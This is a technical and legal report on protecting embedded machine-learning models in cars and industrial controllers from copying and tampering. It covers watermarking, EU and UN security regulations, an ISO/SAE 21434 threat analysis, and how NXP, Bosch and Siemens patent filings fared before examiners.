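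The method needs access to the suspected copy's hidden layers, which the seller is unlikely to grant. A thief can also change the seal without changing the model's answers by reordering neurons. If two neurons produce 3 and 7, swapping them along with their connections gives 7 and 3, but the next layer calculates the same result. According to NXP's own tool documentation, a few extra training steps are enough to make a copy no longer exact.

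#### Chosen invalid inputs and suspicious ones

The abstract of US 11,586,860, *Method for preventing the extraction of a machine learning model* (Assaderaghi and Joye, 2023), describes a check for tampering. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a chosen invalid input. If the model later gives a different answer, somebody has changed it. For example, a motor controller could send its network a temperature outside the sensor's range. Choosing an invalid input is harder with 8-bit images, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 is valid. The check also misses any change that does not affect the chosen answer.

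*Method For Preventing The Extraction Of A Machine Learning Model* (Assaderaghi and Joye, 2020), an NXP patent application, claims a defence against model copying. The developer trains the main model, or a second model beside it, to recognise inputs unrelated to the main model's task. The system answers these with an error message or a random output. NXP filed the application in October 2018, eight months before Bosch's first application on the same subject, so a US examiner could cite it against Bosch's later filings. In a car, the method has the same drawbacks as Bosch's false answers.

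#### Noise on the confidence scores

NXP also supplies software that makes copying through answers more expensive. NXP's *Security for Machine Learning Package* (2025) describes several ways to disturb a model's confidence scores without changing its first choice. One of them replaces each score c with

c + 0.05 + 0.1 × sin(50 × (c − 0.09)).

One method pushes the model's output scores closer to 0 or 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.98 and 0.05 becomes 0.01. Someone trying to copy the model then learns little more than the label from each answer and needs more queries. NXP tested this with up to a million queries. A second method adds fresh random noise to each answer, but an attacker who repeats the same query can average much of it away.

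The calculation takes almost no time, so it would suit a controller. It is less suitable for a pedestrian detector whose braking software relies on the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, a detection scored 0.48 would rise to 0.59 and count as a pedestrian.

### Does the drawing strengthen a copyright claim?

NXP argues that copyright does not normally protect a trained model, because a computer, not a person, creates it. The secret drawing is a person's creative work, so its author automatically owns the copyright. Training on the drawing supposedly adds a protected element to the model. In its launch announcement, NXP (2023) even said that the tool lets developers "copyright their machine learning models".

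NXP's white paper on intellectual property in machine learning, *機械学習における知的財産権の問題*, is more cautious. Written with advice from the lawyer Arnoud Engelfriet, it concludes that copyright probably does not cover a model unless the watermark, the labels or other choices are creative. Even then, according to the paper, a copy may not contain enough of that creativity to convince a court.

The owner would have to argue that a network that recognises a drawing contains a copy of it, even though a classifier cannot output the drawing and its weights do not store it as a picture. If a court accepted this argument, the copyright would still cover the drawing and not the network's ability to detect pedestrians. A thief who removed the watermark would also remove the protected element.

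NXP compares the watermark to Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer whom the editors of a 1975 encyclopedia invented to catch copiers. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar trap in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company, had put invented entries in its directory, and Feist copied four of them into its own. The entries proved the copying, but Rural still lost because its alphabetical list was not creative enough for copyright. The owner of a watermarked model could likewise prove that someone copied it but have no copyright to enforce.

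The white paper cites no court ruling on a watermarked model and says that any prediction of how courts would rule is speculation until they have decided such cases. According to the paper, trade secret law applies to models, but confidentiality terms do not bind someone who buys a product and takes it apart. The watermark is therefore likely to be most useful against a supplier or former employee who received the model in confidence.

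## What the rules for vehicles, machines and AI products require

A watermark helps a manufacturer enforce its own rights in a model. Product security rules instead impose duties on the manufacturer, mainly to protect people who use its cars or work next to its machines. Most of these rules do not mention attacks on neural networks, so the manufacturer has to infer from general duties how well it must protect the weights. This was the position in December 2026:

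| Rule | Covers | Status | Names attacks on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Binding in the EU | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | Binding in the EU | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity | Voluntary | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | Voluntary | Deals with errors rather than attackers |
| GB 44495-2024 | Vehicle cybersecurity in China | Binding for new vehicle types | No |
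| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Voluntary | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not yet |
| CISA and partners' guidance | AI in industrial plants | Advice | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products | Mostly applies from 11 December 2027 | Only for high-risk AI |

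### Cars and their updates

A carmaker in the European Union needs type approval, an authority's confirmation that a vehicle design meets the rules, before it can sell the vehicle. UN Regulations 155 and 156 are among those rules. According to Modulos' *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, both have applied to all new registrations since 7 July 2024.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle's development, production and use. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must also assess the risks and take proportionate measures. An annex lists threats to consider, including stolen cryptographic keys, manipulated sensor signals and the extraction of proprietary software ("product piracy"). Extracting a model's weight file fits that last description, so a carmaker can hardly leave it out of the assessment. But the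 Regulation does not specify how strong the protection must be.

Under Regulation 156, new weights for the pedestrian detector are subject to the same rules as any other software update. The carmaker must protect the update's authenticity and integrity and check whether it affects an approved function. If the installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The counter that stops attackers from reinstalling outdated files can also block a return to the previous version, so the car should raise the counter only once the new version works.

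Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, which is a standard and not a law, to show that they meet Regulation 155. It sets out a method for analysing threats to any electronic part of a vehicle and leaves the manufacturer to decide which parts and data need protection.

China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Types approved earlier have until January 2028. The standard requires a management system and also sets technical requirements and tests for the finished vehicle. For example, the car must protect data that affects driving safety, such as braking parameters, against unauthorised changes. This requirement does not cover copying. The weights of a pedestrian detector also affect braking, so a carmaker would be wise to protect them in the same way.

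### Article 15 of the AI Act and the exemption for vehicles

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's AI Act site, is the most explicit rule on attacks against models. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define "confidentiality attacks", which could cover both the theft of weights and the recovery of private training data. It does not mention fault injection, but it requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their outputs, which includes attackers who use a pulse to change the weights.

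*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of a wrong output from natural ones, such as conditions that differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act covers both. Its paragraph on errors and faults suggests backup or fail-safe plans, such as simple fixed rules that can take over from a motor-control network.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to a type-approved car. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the vehicle regulations in Section B, and only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, according to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts technical rules on AI safety components under Regulation 2019/2144, the main law on vehicle safety.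 Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces the same instruction for the general law on vehicle approval.

These instructions took effect on 27 July 2026, too late for the latest rules on driverless vehicles. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to register unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, previously limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. Its recitals and articles do not refer to the AI Act. It requires the manufacturer's safety management to cover contracted suppliers, which matters for a network that passes through another company's software tools.

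Modulos gives 2 August 2028 as the start of high-risk duties for AI safety components in type-approved vehicles. That date applies to AI in regulated products generally, but because of the Section B exemption, carmakers will have to meet Article 15's requirements only if the Commission writes them into vehicle law.

#### Later dates for everyone else

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. A network that shuts down an overheating turbine in a power station could fall under Annex III, which includes safety components in electricity supply. A network that determines when a lift door may close could fall under Annex I, because lifts are still in its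 Section A.

The Omnibus also defines "safety component" more narrowly. A model that only optimises performance or checks quality does not count as one unless its failure would endanger people or property. TRUMPF's model for finding good laser settings would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lift maker would have to judge whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

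Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports in its October 2026 update that only one such standard has appeared. It covers quality management, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on a recognised standard for the attacks named in Article 15.

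### Machines and factories

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software. The machine's control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. If a neural network controls a dangerous movement, these duties extend to its weights, although the requirements do not mention them. Copying the weights without changing them creates no hazard, so the Regulation offers little protection against theft.

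Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's list, so Article 15 would have applied to it directly. The Omnibus moved it to Section B, alongside cars. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15. These must apply by 2 August 2028, whereas the vehicle rules have no such deadline. Until standards for machinery are available, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

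IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-2 lists technical requirements for components such as PLCs and grades these requirements by four security levels, which range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources. An embedded device must check the integrity of its software at start-up. From level 2, it must also protect its diagnostic ports and resist and detect physical tampering. A manufacturer can apply the general requirements on integrity and confidentiality to a weight file, but the series gives no guidance on preventing attackers from extracting a model through its answers.

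In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. It names the manipulation of data and models as a risk and advises operators to keep people in charge, have a safe fallback and avoid leaving safety decisions to large language models. The guidance is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, who usually cannot change how a controller stores its model weights but can ask about it before buying.

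### Connected products and the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces Article 2, which excludes products covered by Regulation 2019/2144. The European Commission explains in a memorandum that UN Regulation 155 already sets security requirements for those vehicles. The exclusion depends on how the product reaches the customer. According to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, systems delivered in an approved vehicle are exempt, but the same systems sold separately outside the approval regime are not. A pedestrian warning camera sold as an accessory would therefore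 have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, while the detector built into a new car would not.

Factory controllers are not exempt, and a machine with digital components must meet both this Act and the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer must protect the confidentiality of stored data, for example by encryption, and protect programs and data against changes that the user has not authorised. These requirements protect the user from outsiders, but they do not clearly oblige the manufacturer to hide a model from the customer who bought the controller, who may be the person most likely to steal it.

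According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their cybersecurity risk assessments. By meeting the Act's security requirements, they can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as their declaration of conformity covers it. The high-risk classification for AI in machines begins only in August 2028, so manufacturers will have only the general duties to follow for the first eight months.

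The Act also requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Industrial controllers often stay in use much longer, so their support period should be longer too. Siemens planned no fix for one PC-based controller affected by its shared key. Such a decision will be harder to justify for a product sold after December 2027.

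### A threat analysis for the pedestrian detector

Under ISO/SAE 21434, an analyst first identifies an asset, such as a model's weights, and a property worth protecting, such as their secrecy. The analyst then describes the damage if that property is lost and the path an attacker might take. The analyst rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of the attack, and combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The manufacturer then decides how to treat the risk.

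This invented example assumes a detector whose encrypted weights are protected about as well as those in Tesla's HW4 computer:

| | Stolen weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Property lost | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| Damage | A competitor sells a copy of the detector | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Attack path | Buy a used controller, get past the start-up check with a glitch, obtain the key and decrypt the file | Gain access to one particular car, defeat the same check and replace the file |

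The feasibility ratings use the standard's points method. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The last column assumes that the manufacturer has switched to a chip with effective glitch detection:

| Factor | Stolen | Altered | Altered, better chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
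| Knowledge needed | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Custom-made: 7 |
| Total | 11 | 18 | 34 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Very low |
| Impact on road users | Negligible | Severe | Severe |
| Risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The times are for an attacker who repeats a published glitch. The thief can work undisturbed on a controller from a scrapyard, but the saboteur needs time alone with the victim's car. The saboteur also has to produce weights that make the detector miss pedestrians without seeming obviously faulty. The car checks its software at every start, so the manipulation also has to survive the next check.

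Theft is therefore much easier, yet its risk is only 1 because the standard requires the analyst to rate harm to road users, in terms of safety, finances, operation of the vehicle and privacy. Copying a detector costs the carmaker money but doesn't endanger the people in and around the car. An altered detector could kill someone, and the standard gives that harm its highest safety rating.

A carmaker can add a category for its own losses. If it rated the loss of the detector as severe, the high feasibility of theft would raise that risk to 5, above the risk of sabotage. Whether confidentiality or integrity ranks higher therefore depends on whose harm the analyst counts. An engineer who reads "risk 1" should check whose harm was counted before concluding that the weights don't need encryption.

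Keeping the weights secret can also reduce the physical danger. The table assumes that the saboteur has already copied them from another controller and can prepare the changes at leisure. If encryption prevented the copying, the saboteur would need confidential knowledge, which would add 7 points and raise the total from 18 to 25. Feasibility would then fall to very low, and the risk would drop from 4 to 2 even without the better chip. This benefit disappears if the saboteur is willing to install any network that fails to detect pedestrians.

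The analyst should treat stickers designed using a stolen copy of the model as a separate threat with its own safety rating. Otherwise, the analysis will omit the harm they could cause.

The manufacturer can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. It would probably reduce the risk of altered weights with the better chip, repeated checks and a backup function. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact always has a risk of at least 2, so the manufacturer has to accept the remaining risk and give reasons. If it considered only road users, it could retain the risk of theft. It would still have a business reason to encrypt the weights, and could share some of the loss through contracts with suppliers.

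A complete analysis would include other attack paths, such as a manipulated update from the carmaker's own build system. That attack requires no access to any particular car and could reach a whole vehicle series, so the carmaker should not base the level of protection for its signing keys on the result for one glitched car.

### Functional safety and security

Security standards deal with people who cause harm on purpose, while functional safety standards deal with harm that nobody intended. The detector may miss the same pedestrian in either case, but different standards apply:

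| Why the detector misses a pedestrian | Standard |
|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit in the weights | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun blinds a camera that works as designed | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included too few wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| An attacker flips a bit in the weights | ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO 26262 assigns safety functions to levels from A to D. As Scholz and colleagues explain, higher levels bring stricter limits on hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead of a maximum failure rate. These include fault injection, which engineers use here to check that a safety mechanism responds.

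ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or heavy rain, that expose the limits of a sensor or function. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on training data, testing and monitoring for AI in vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors but not attacks, so a manufacturer that follows it still needs to analyze attacks separately.

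The goals of safety and security teams can conflict. A security engineer may want to install a corrected detector the day after somebody publishes an attack, but Scholz and colleagues point out that changing the model requires rechecking the safety assumptions, because a model with new weights can make mistakes that the old one did not. A carmaker can shorten the delay by preparing and automating the safety tests in advance. Any security alarm that can shut down the detector also needs a safety analysis.

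### Whether the existing standards are enough

The argument for keeping to existing standards is that they don't depend on a particular technology. The threat analysis above treated the weights like any other file and needed no special category for machine learning. Separate AI rules can also make manufacturers prove the same thing twice. European Union lawmakers cited possible overlaps when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, and a heavier compliance burden than expected when they postponed the high-risk rules.

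Scholz and colleagues disagree, at least about safety, because ISO 26262 covers the hardware and software on which a network runs but not failures caused by inadequate training data. Traditional safety analysis traces a hazard back to a cause, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A network's wrong answer often has no such clear cause, so engineers have to base the safety argument on properties such as robustness and on the coverage of the training data. The researchers consider ISO/PAS 8800 a start, but find little guidance on combining it with the older standards. Two of the researchers work for the chip maker Infineon, which would benefit from clearer rules for the AI functions it wants to sell.

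Breier and Hou's criticism of ISO/SAE 21434 is different because it would apply even to a controller without a neural network. If the carmaker used either of the two example methods that rate every physical attack "very low", the risk of altered weights in the worked example would be 2 from the start, and the carmaker might never consider the better chip.

The existing method seems adequate for stolen and altered weights if the analyst chooses the ratings carefully. Adversarial stickers are harder to handle this way. An analyst can list them as a threat, but there may be no faulty program to repair, and the available guarantees cover changes far smaller than a sticker. Neither ISO/SAE 21434 nor the AI Act specifies how often a detector may fail under such an attack. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity.

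For machinery, EU lawmakers have partly accepted both arguments. They kept machinery under its own law and required the Commission to set AI requirements under that law by August 2028. The Commission has no such deadline for cars.

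## How these patents are drafted and what they protect

The rules for cars and machines mostly let manufacturers choose their own defences, but a patent can stop them from using some of these. A patent on a defence does not cover the model that the defence protects. Claim 21 of NXP's patent, for example, covers adding a drawing to training images and training a network on them. Someone who copies a pedestrian detector containing NXP's watermark does neither, so they do not infringe the claim, though a competitor that watermarks its own detector in the same way may well infringe it. NXP tells customers that patent law does not apply directly to most of the intellectual property in a model.

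### Six filings compared

The last filing in the table deals with unsafe outputs rather than attackers. The table includes it because its examination shows how US law treats claims of this type.

| Owner and document | Threat | Where the protection acts | Hardware named in claim 1 | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch, US 18/529,714 | Physical attacks | Hidden layers, during each run | None | Inventor's 2020 paper, on distorted images | Final rejection, January 2026 |
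| Bosch, US 2023/0050484 | Copying through answers | The model's input | None | None | Pending in 2025 |
| Bosch and Carnegie Mellon, US 12,254,384 | Manipulated inputs | Repeated noisy runs | A sensor (as published) | Inventors' 2019 paper | Granted in Europe and the US |
| Siemens, EP 4198782 | Use of a stolen model | Signals before they reach the model | A machine controller (in the abstract) | Other researchers' tests on images | Application |
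| NXP, US 11,809,531 | Copying | Training, then a test of the suspected copy | None | NXP's test on ten classes of photos | Granted |
| Siemens, US 17/674,123 | Unsafe outputs | Between the model and the machine | A control device | A gas turbine as an example | Rejected again, February 2026 |

None of these claims requires a particular accelerator or a hardware security module, so a rival cannot avoid them by choosing another chip. Bosch's claim 1 covers "protecting an embedded machine learning model from at least one physical attack". Only some dependent claims, such as claim 9, add that the model runs on an embedded system, which suggests Bosch wanted claim 1 to be broader.

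*Machine Learning Model Protection* (2024), in the European Patent Office's records, is an even broader example. Its method turns a model's parameters into software and then applies "one or more software protection techniques" to it. The search report lists three documents marked X, meaning that each on its own casts doubt on whether the invention is new or inventive. According to Prosecution Insights, a US examiner also rejected claims of the American counterpart over earlier work.

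#### Devices and programs

Most of these filings claim a method first, then a device and a program that carry it out. Bosch's claim 11, for example, covers "a device for data processing which is configured to perform the method". The separate claims matter because different people infringe them. A method claim applies to whoever carries out the steps, who might be the driver if the method runs on a monitor in a car. A device claim applies to the company that makes or sells the controller, and a program claim can apply to its software supplier.

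A patent that claims only a method is weaker when two companies split the steps, as in Siemens's method with a secret key. The supplier transforms the training signals and trains the model, and the customer's controller transforms the later readings. If a claim requires all these steps, neither company performs the whole method alone, so the patent owner has to show that one is responsible for the other's steps.

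Claims to computer programs need different wording in different countries. The European Patent Office accepts them if the program has a technical effect. In the United States, a program by itself is not in a category that can be patented, so applicants claim a storage medium that contains it, as Siemens and Carnegie Mellon's lawyers did. The examiner objected to Bosch's claim 10, and Bosch rewrote it as a version of the method in which a program prompts a computer to perform the steps. According to Prosecution Insights, the examiner then withdrew the objection. But because the new claim covers a method, it may no longer cover a company that only sells the program.

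#### Fallback positions

Dependent claims are the usual fallback if claim 1 fails. The smoothing application by Cohen and colleagues also has seven independent claims, which repeat the same calculation and attach it to training, a remote server, a sensor or an actuator. A competitor would have to defeat all seven. The drafting was not especially careful, however, since published claims 18 and 23 are identical.

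Some of the filings also contain apparent translation errors. Bosch's claim 5 refers to "feature cards" instead of feature maps, probably a literal translation of the German *Merkmalskarten*. The examiner understood what Bosch meant, but in a lawsuit the other side could dispute the meaning of the unfamiliar term.

#### Descriptions that leave everything open

In *Control Device for Controlling a Technical System*, Hein, Weber and colleagues (2022) write that computers, processors, custom chips or programmable chips can implement Siemens's safety module. The controlled system can be a gas turbine, a robot, a motor vehicle, a power grid, a 3D printer or "another machine, another device or another installation".

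Such lists make it easier to argue that a later product falls under the patent. They are quick to write, whereas experiments take time and might show that a method works only in some cases. NXP reported a success rate for its watermark, but Bosch's application on locking out copiers gives neither results nor a threshold.

A machine learning patent application can fail if it leaves out technical details. In 2020, a board of appeal of the European Patent Office upheld the refusal of an application that used a neural network to calculate blood flow from the heart (T 161/18), because it did not explain which data were suitable for training the network. The office's guidelines now require enough detail about the mathematics and the training data to reproduce the technical effect.

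### Why Siemens claims the control of a machine

European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". A claim that mentions a computer normally avoids this exclusion. Inventive step is the harder test, because the European Patent Office counts only features that contribute to solving a technical problem. Its Guidelines for Examination treat neural networks, trained or not, as abstract mathematics unless they serve a technical purpose, such as detecting irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor. If the network has such a purpose, the steps for training it can also count towards inventive step.

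The European Patent Office's abstract of Siemens's key method ends with the controller using the model's output to control the machine. This step gives the mathematics a technical purpose, but the protection works without it, because a model that receives wrongly transformed signals gives wrong answers whether or not a machine is attached.

The stated purpose may still be too general. Under the guidelines, "controlling a technical system" is not sufficient, and the purpose should be specific, such as controlling a steel cooling process. The title of Siemens's application on the safety module uses almost the same words as the insufficient example. A claim limited to gas turbines would be more likely to meet this requirement but would not cover robots or power grids.

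Two decisions by the European Patent Office's highest board affect these claims. In March 2021, the board held in G 1/19 that simulations follow the same rules as other computer-implemented inventions, so a claim to calculated numbers must generally at least imply a technical use for them. In June 2025, it ruled in G 1/24 that examiners must always consult the description when interpreting a claim, and the office's 2026 guidelines follow that ruling.

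The ruling could work against Siemens. Hein and colleagues define control to include the "output and use of control-relevant data or signals", such as forecasts and monitoring data. An examiner could conclude from this definition that the claimed "controlling" does not require anything to move.

The European Patent Office's record of *Control System for Controlling a Technical System* (2022) lists no grant for the European version. Its search report marks a 2018 overview of machine learning safety with an X.

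### Abstract ideas in the United States

US courts exclude abstract ideas from patents. Examiners first ask whether a claim contains one, such as a calculation or something a person could do mentally. If it does, they ask whether the claim's other features turn the idea into a practical application or add something beyond conventional technology.

In July 2024, the US patent office published an example involving a neural network that detects anomalies. A claim to a chip with a particular arrangement of circuits passes the test for patent eligibility, but a claim to training a network and using it to detect anomalies fails. A third claim passes because it also covers dropping malicious network traffic and blocking its source.

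By this standard, Bosch's claim 1, on detecting physical attacks, looks vulnerable because it ends with detection. Claim 7, which covers stopping the model or blocking its inputs, is closer to the successful example. Yet the final rejection contains no objection of this kind to either claim, so the outcome evidently depends on the examiner as well as the wording.

The law and the guidance both moved in 2025, in different directions:

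- In April, the federal appeals court for patents decided *Recentive v. Fox*. It held that applying established machine learning methods to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent.
- In August, the patent office reminded examiners not to call something a mental process if a person could not practically do it in their head. In doubtful cases, they should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not ineligible.
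- In September, a panel of the office decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned training a model on a new task without losing its ability to do an earlier one. The panel accepted this as an improvement in how the model itself works. The office made the decision binding on its examiners in November and announced matching changes to its examination manual in December.

Examiners do not apply *Desjardins* uniformly. In one case on Prosecution Insights, its reasoning was applied to a patent application on robustness to manipulated inputs, whose description explains how adding scaled noise improves the model. In another case there, the applicant relied on *Desjardins* to defend a training method, but the examiner found the connection unclear and called the claimed loss function an abstract idea.

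Mentioning security or a machine does not guarantee that a claim is eligible for a patent either. According to Prosecution Insights, one examiner treated a classifier hardened against adversarial examples as an abstract idea carried out by generic computer parts. Another examiner rejected all 20 claims of an application on monitoring a machine's sensor readings with a trained model, even though claim 1 named a machine with a mechanical component.

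The office's guidance does not bind the courts. A company may therefore get a patent under *Desjardins* and lose it when it sues a competitor who relies on *Recentive*.

### Siemens's safety module before the examiner

Siemens's application 17/674,123 concerns networks that control machines. A common precaution is to check each action the trained network chooses and correct any that would exceed a limit. Hein and colleagues point out that a network restricted in this way often performs below its best because it never learned to allow for the corrections.

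Suppose a network proposes a gas feed of 80 and an air feed of 40 for a turbine, but the gas feed must not exceed 60 in the turbine's current state. A separate safety check lowers the gas to 60 and leaves the air at 40, although 30 would be right for that amount of gas. Siemens puts its safety module between the network and the turbine during training too, so the training measures how the turbine performs with 60 and 40 and can adjust the network to propose 30 for the air.

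Backpropagation trains a network by calculating how small changes in its output affect performance. With a hard limit of 60, proposals of 80 and 81 both become 60, so the change between them has no effect. The description therefore suggests building the module so that software can calculate a gradient through it, or using training methods that need no gradient. The English text calls the first option a "distinguishable mapping", evidently meaning "differentiable".

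#### The rejections

Siemens filed the US application in February 2022, a year after the European one. The examiner first rejected it in June 2025 and issued a final rejection on 26 September, the day of the *Desjardins* decision. Siemens amended claim 1 and paid for further examination. Under the new wording, the safety information includes rules, conditions or limit values for each state of the machine, and the module checks whether an action would push an operating parameter past its limit.

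On 3 February 2026, the examiner rejected all 13 claims again, both as an abstract idea and as obvious. The action, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Control Device for Controlling a Technical System*, does not mention *Desjardins*. The dispute over the abstract idea came down to four points:

| Siemens's argument | The examiner's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can check a running machine in real time with pen and paper | The claim does not require real time or set any time limit |
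| Checking a limit value is a specific mechanism | A person can make that check mentally, and an abstract idea cannot itself supply the technical improvement |
| Training with the safety module improves control | The claim does not explain how the training works |
| Controlling the machine is essential to the invention | It only names a field of use and changes nothing in the earlier steps |

The last answer shows that a claim written for Europe can fare poorly in the United States. The US examiner treated the controlling step as an "incidental or token addition", although that step supplies a technical purpose at the European Patent Office.

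The examiner also objected that this step uses "an" admissible control signal, without referring back to the one the module produced earlier. That reading seems too strict, because the earlier signal belongs to the training and the machine needs new signals when it operates. Under the claim, the safety module outputs these new signals. Siemens could avoid the objection by stating that the module converts the operating signals in the same way.

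A gas turbine may need an answer faster than any person could give one, but claim 1 mentions neither a turbine nor a deadline, which weakens the real-time argument. The claim also describes the control device mainly by its function, so the examiner interpreted it through the description, which lists many kinds of possible hardware, and concluded that it covers computers and processors in general.

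#### What Siemens could still claim

Even if its claim is eligible, Siemens has to overcome the obviousness rejection. The examiner combined an earlier application by Kalabic with an application by Nishi. Kalabic describes a supervisor that checks a learning controller's commands, replaces unsafe ones and adds a safety penalty to the controller's training. Nishi describes a device that reads in safety requirements. Siemens argued that predicting a constraint violation differs from checking a limit value, but a limit value is a constraint.

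Claim 2 looks more promising because it requires backpropagation through the safety module and then through the network. The examiner relied on a third application, by Pietquin, but the cited passage describes training two neural networks and mentions no safety module between them. If Siemens moved claim 2 into claim 1 and described how the module passes the gradient to the network, Siemens could also argue, as in *Desjardins*, that the claimed method improves the training itself.

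Claim 6 offers Siemens another way to answer the examiner's objections. In this claim, the module considers how much training data exists for the machine's current state, so that it can reject an action when the network was trained on few examples of that state. The passages the examiner cited against the claim describe collecting data and calculating safety margins, but not counting the training data for each state. Siemens would still have to persuade the examiner that this is more than a mental step.

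### Publishing a defence or keeping it secret

A company can keep its defence as a trade secret instead of patenting it. The law firm CMS calls trade secrets a weak form of protection, because a secret that becomes public is lost for good. A patent gives up to 20 years of protection in return for disclosing the invention. CMS was writing about models that outsiders can reconstruct from their outputs, but a defence inside a controller also loses its secrecy if somebody opens the device and publishes how it works.

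Trade secret law also does not stop a competitor from developing the same thing independently. NXP's *BL Securing Machine Learning* describes how someone accused of copying a model can easily claim to have collected similar data themselves. A patent can be enforced against independent developers too, so its owner does not have to prove copying.

Publishing a patent helps attackers more against some defences than others. NXP's watermark can still work after publication, because the owner keeps the drawing and the chosen classes secret. Bosch's monitor is more exposed, because an attacker who knows that it adds up each feature map can look for faults that leave the sums almost unchanged. A company that patents a defence should therefore make the defence's security depend on a key or another secret that the patent does not reveal.

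The owner also has to find out who is using the invention. *Digital Inventions* (Weibel, 2021) lists the algorithm, training, data processing and workflow as patentable parts of machine learning, alongside the label "detectability / exploitability". Weibel was Siemens's chief counsel for intellectual property. An outsider can often observe a workflow, but can rarely tell how a rival trained a network or whether the rival's controller sums feature maps.

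If a rival encrypts its software and closes the debug ports, the patent owner may be unable to check whether the software contains the patented defence. A US court can order the rival to hand over technical documents, and several European countries allow court-ordered inspections, but the owner first needs enough evidence to bring a case or justify the inspection. A claim to something visible from outside, such as a controller that will not start without a valid key, is therefore easier to enforce than a claim to a calculation in a hidden layer.

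A company that applies for a patent can still keep the invention secret if it withdraws the application before publication, normally within 18 months. If a competitor later patents the same idea, German and US law may let the company continue its own earlier use, though the conditions differ between the two countries.

### Why companies file anyway

Weibel argues that patents are shifting from creating monopolies to documenting who contributed what, so that companies can share technology on fair terms: "One can only share what he or she owns." A company that runs Siemens's controllers with another firm's models needs to know which parts it may use and pay for. Weibel heads a large patent department, but the argument explains why a patent can be worth having even if its owner never sues.

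Patents also help in disputes over other technology. If a competitor sues Bosch over a camera, Bosch can search its own portfolio for a patent the competitor infringes and negotiate a cross-licence. This works only against companies that make products, since a firm that just owns patents makes nothing that could infringe Bosch's.

A published patent application can block a rival's claims even if it hasn't been granted. Prosecution Insights' *Protection of Neural Networks Against Cloning Attacks* (2026) shows this happening to Irdeto, which applied to patent a method that counts a user's queries outside a model's task and takes countermeasures once the count passes a threshold. The examiner rejected the main claims, mostly because of earlier applications by Michiels and Veshchikov, who are also named as inventors on NXP patents.

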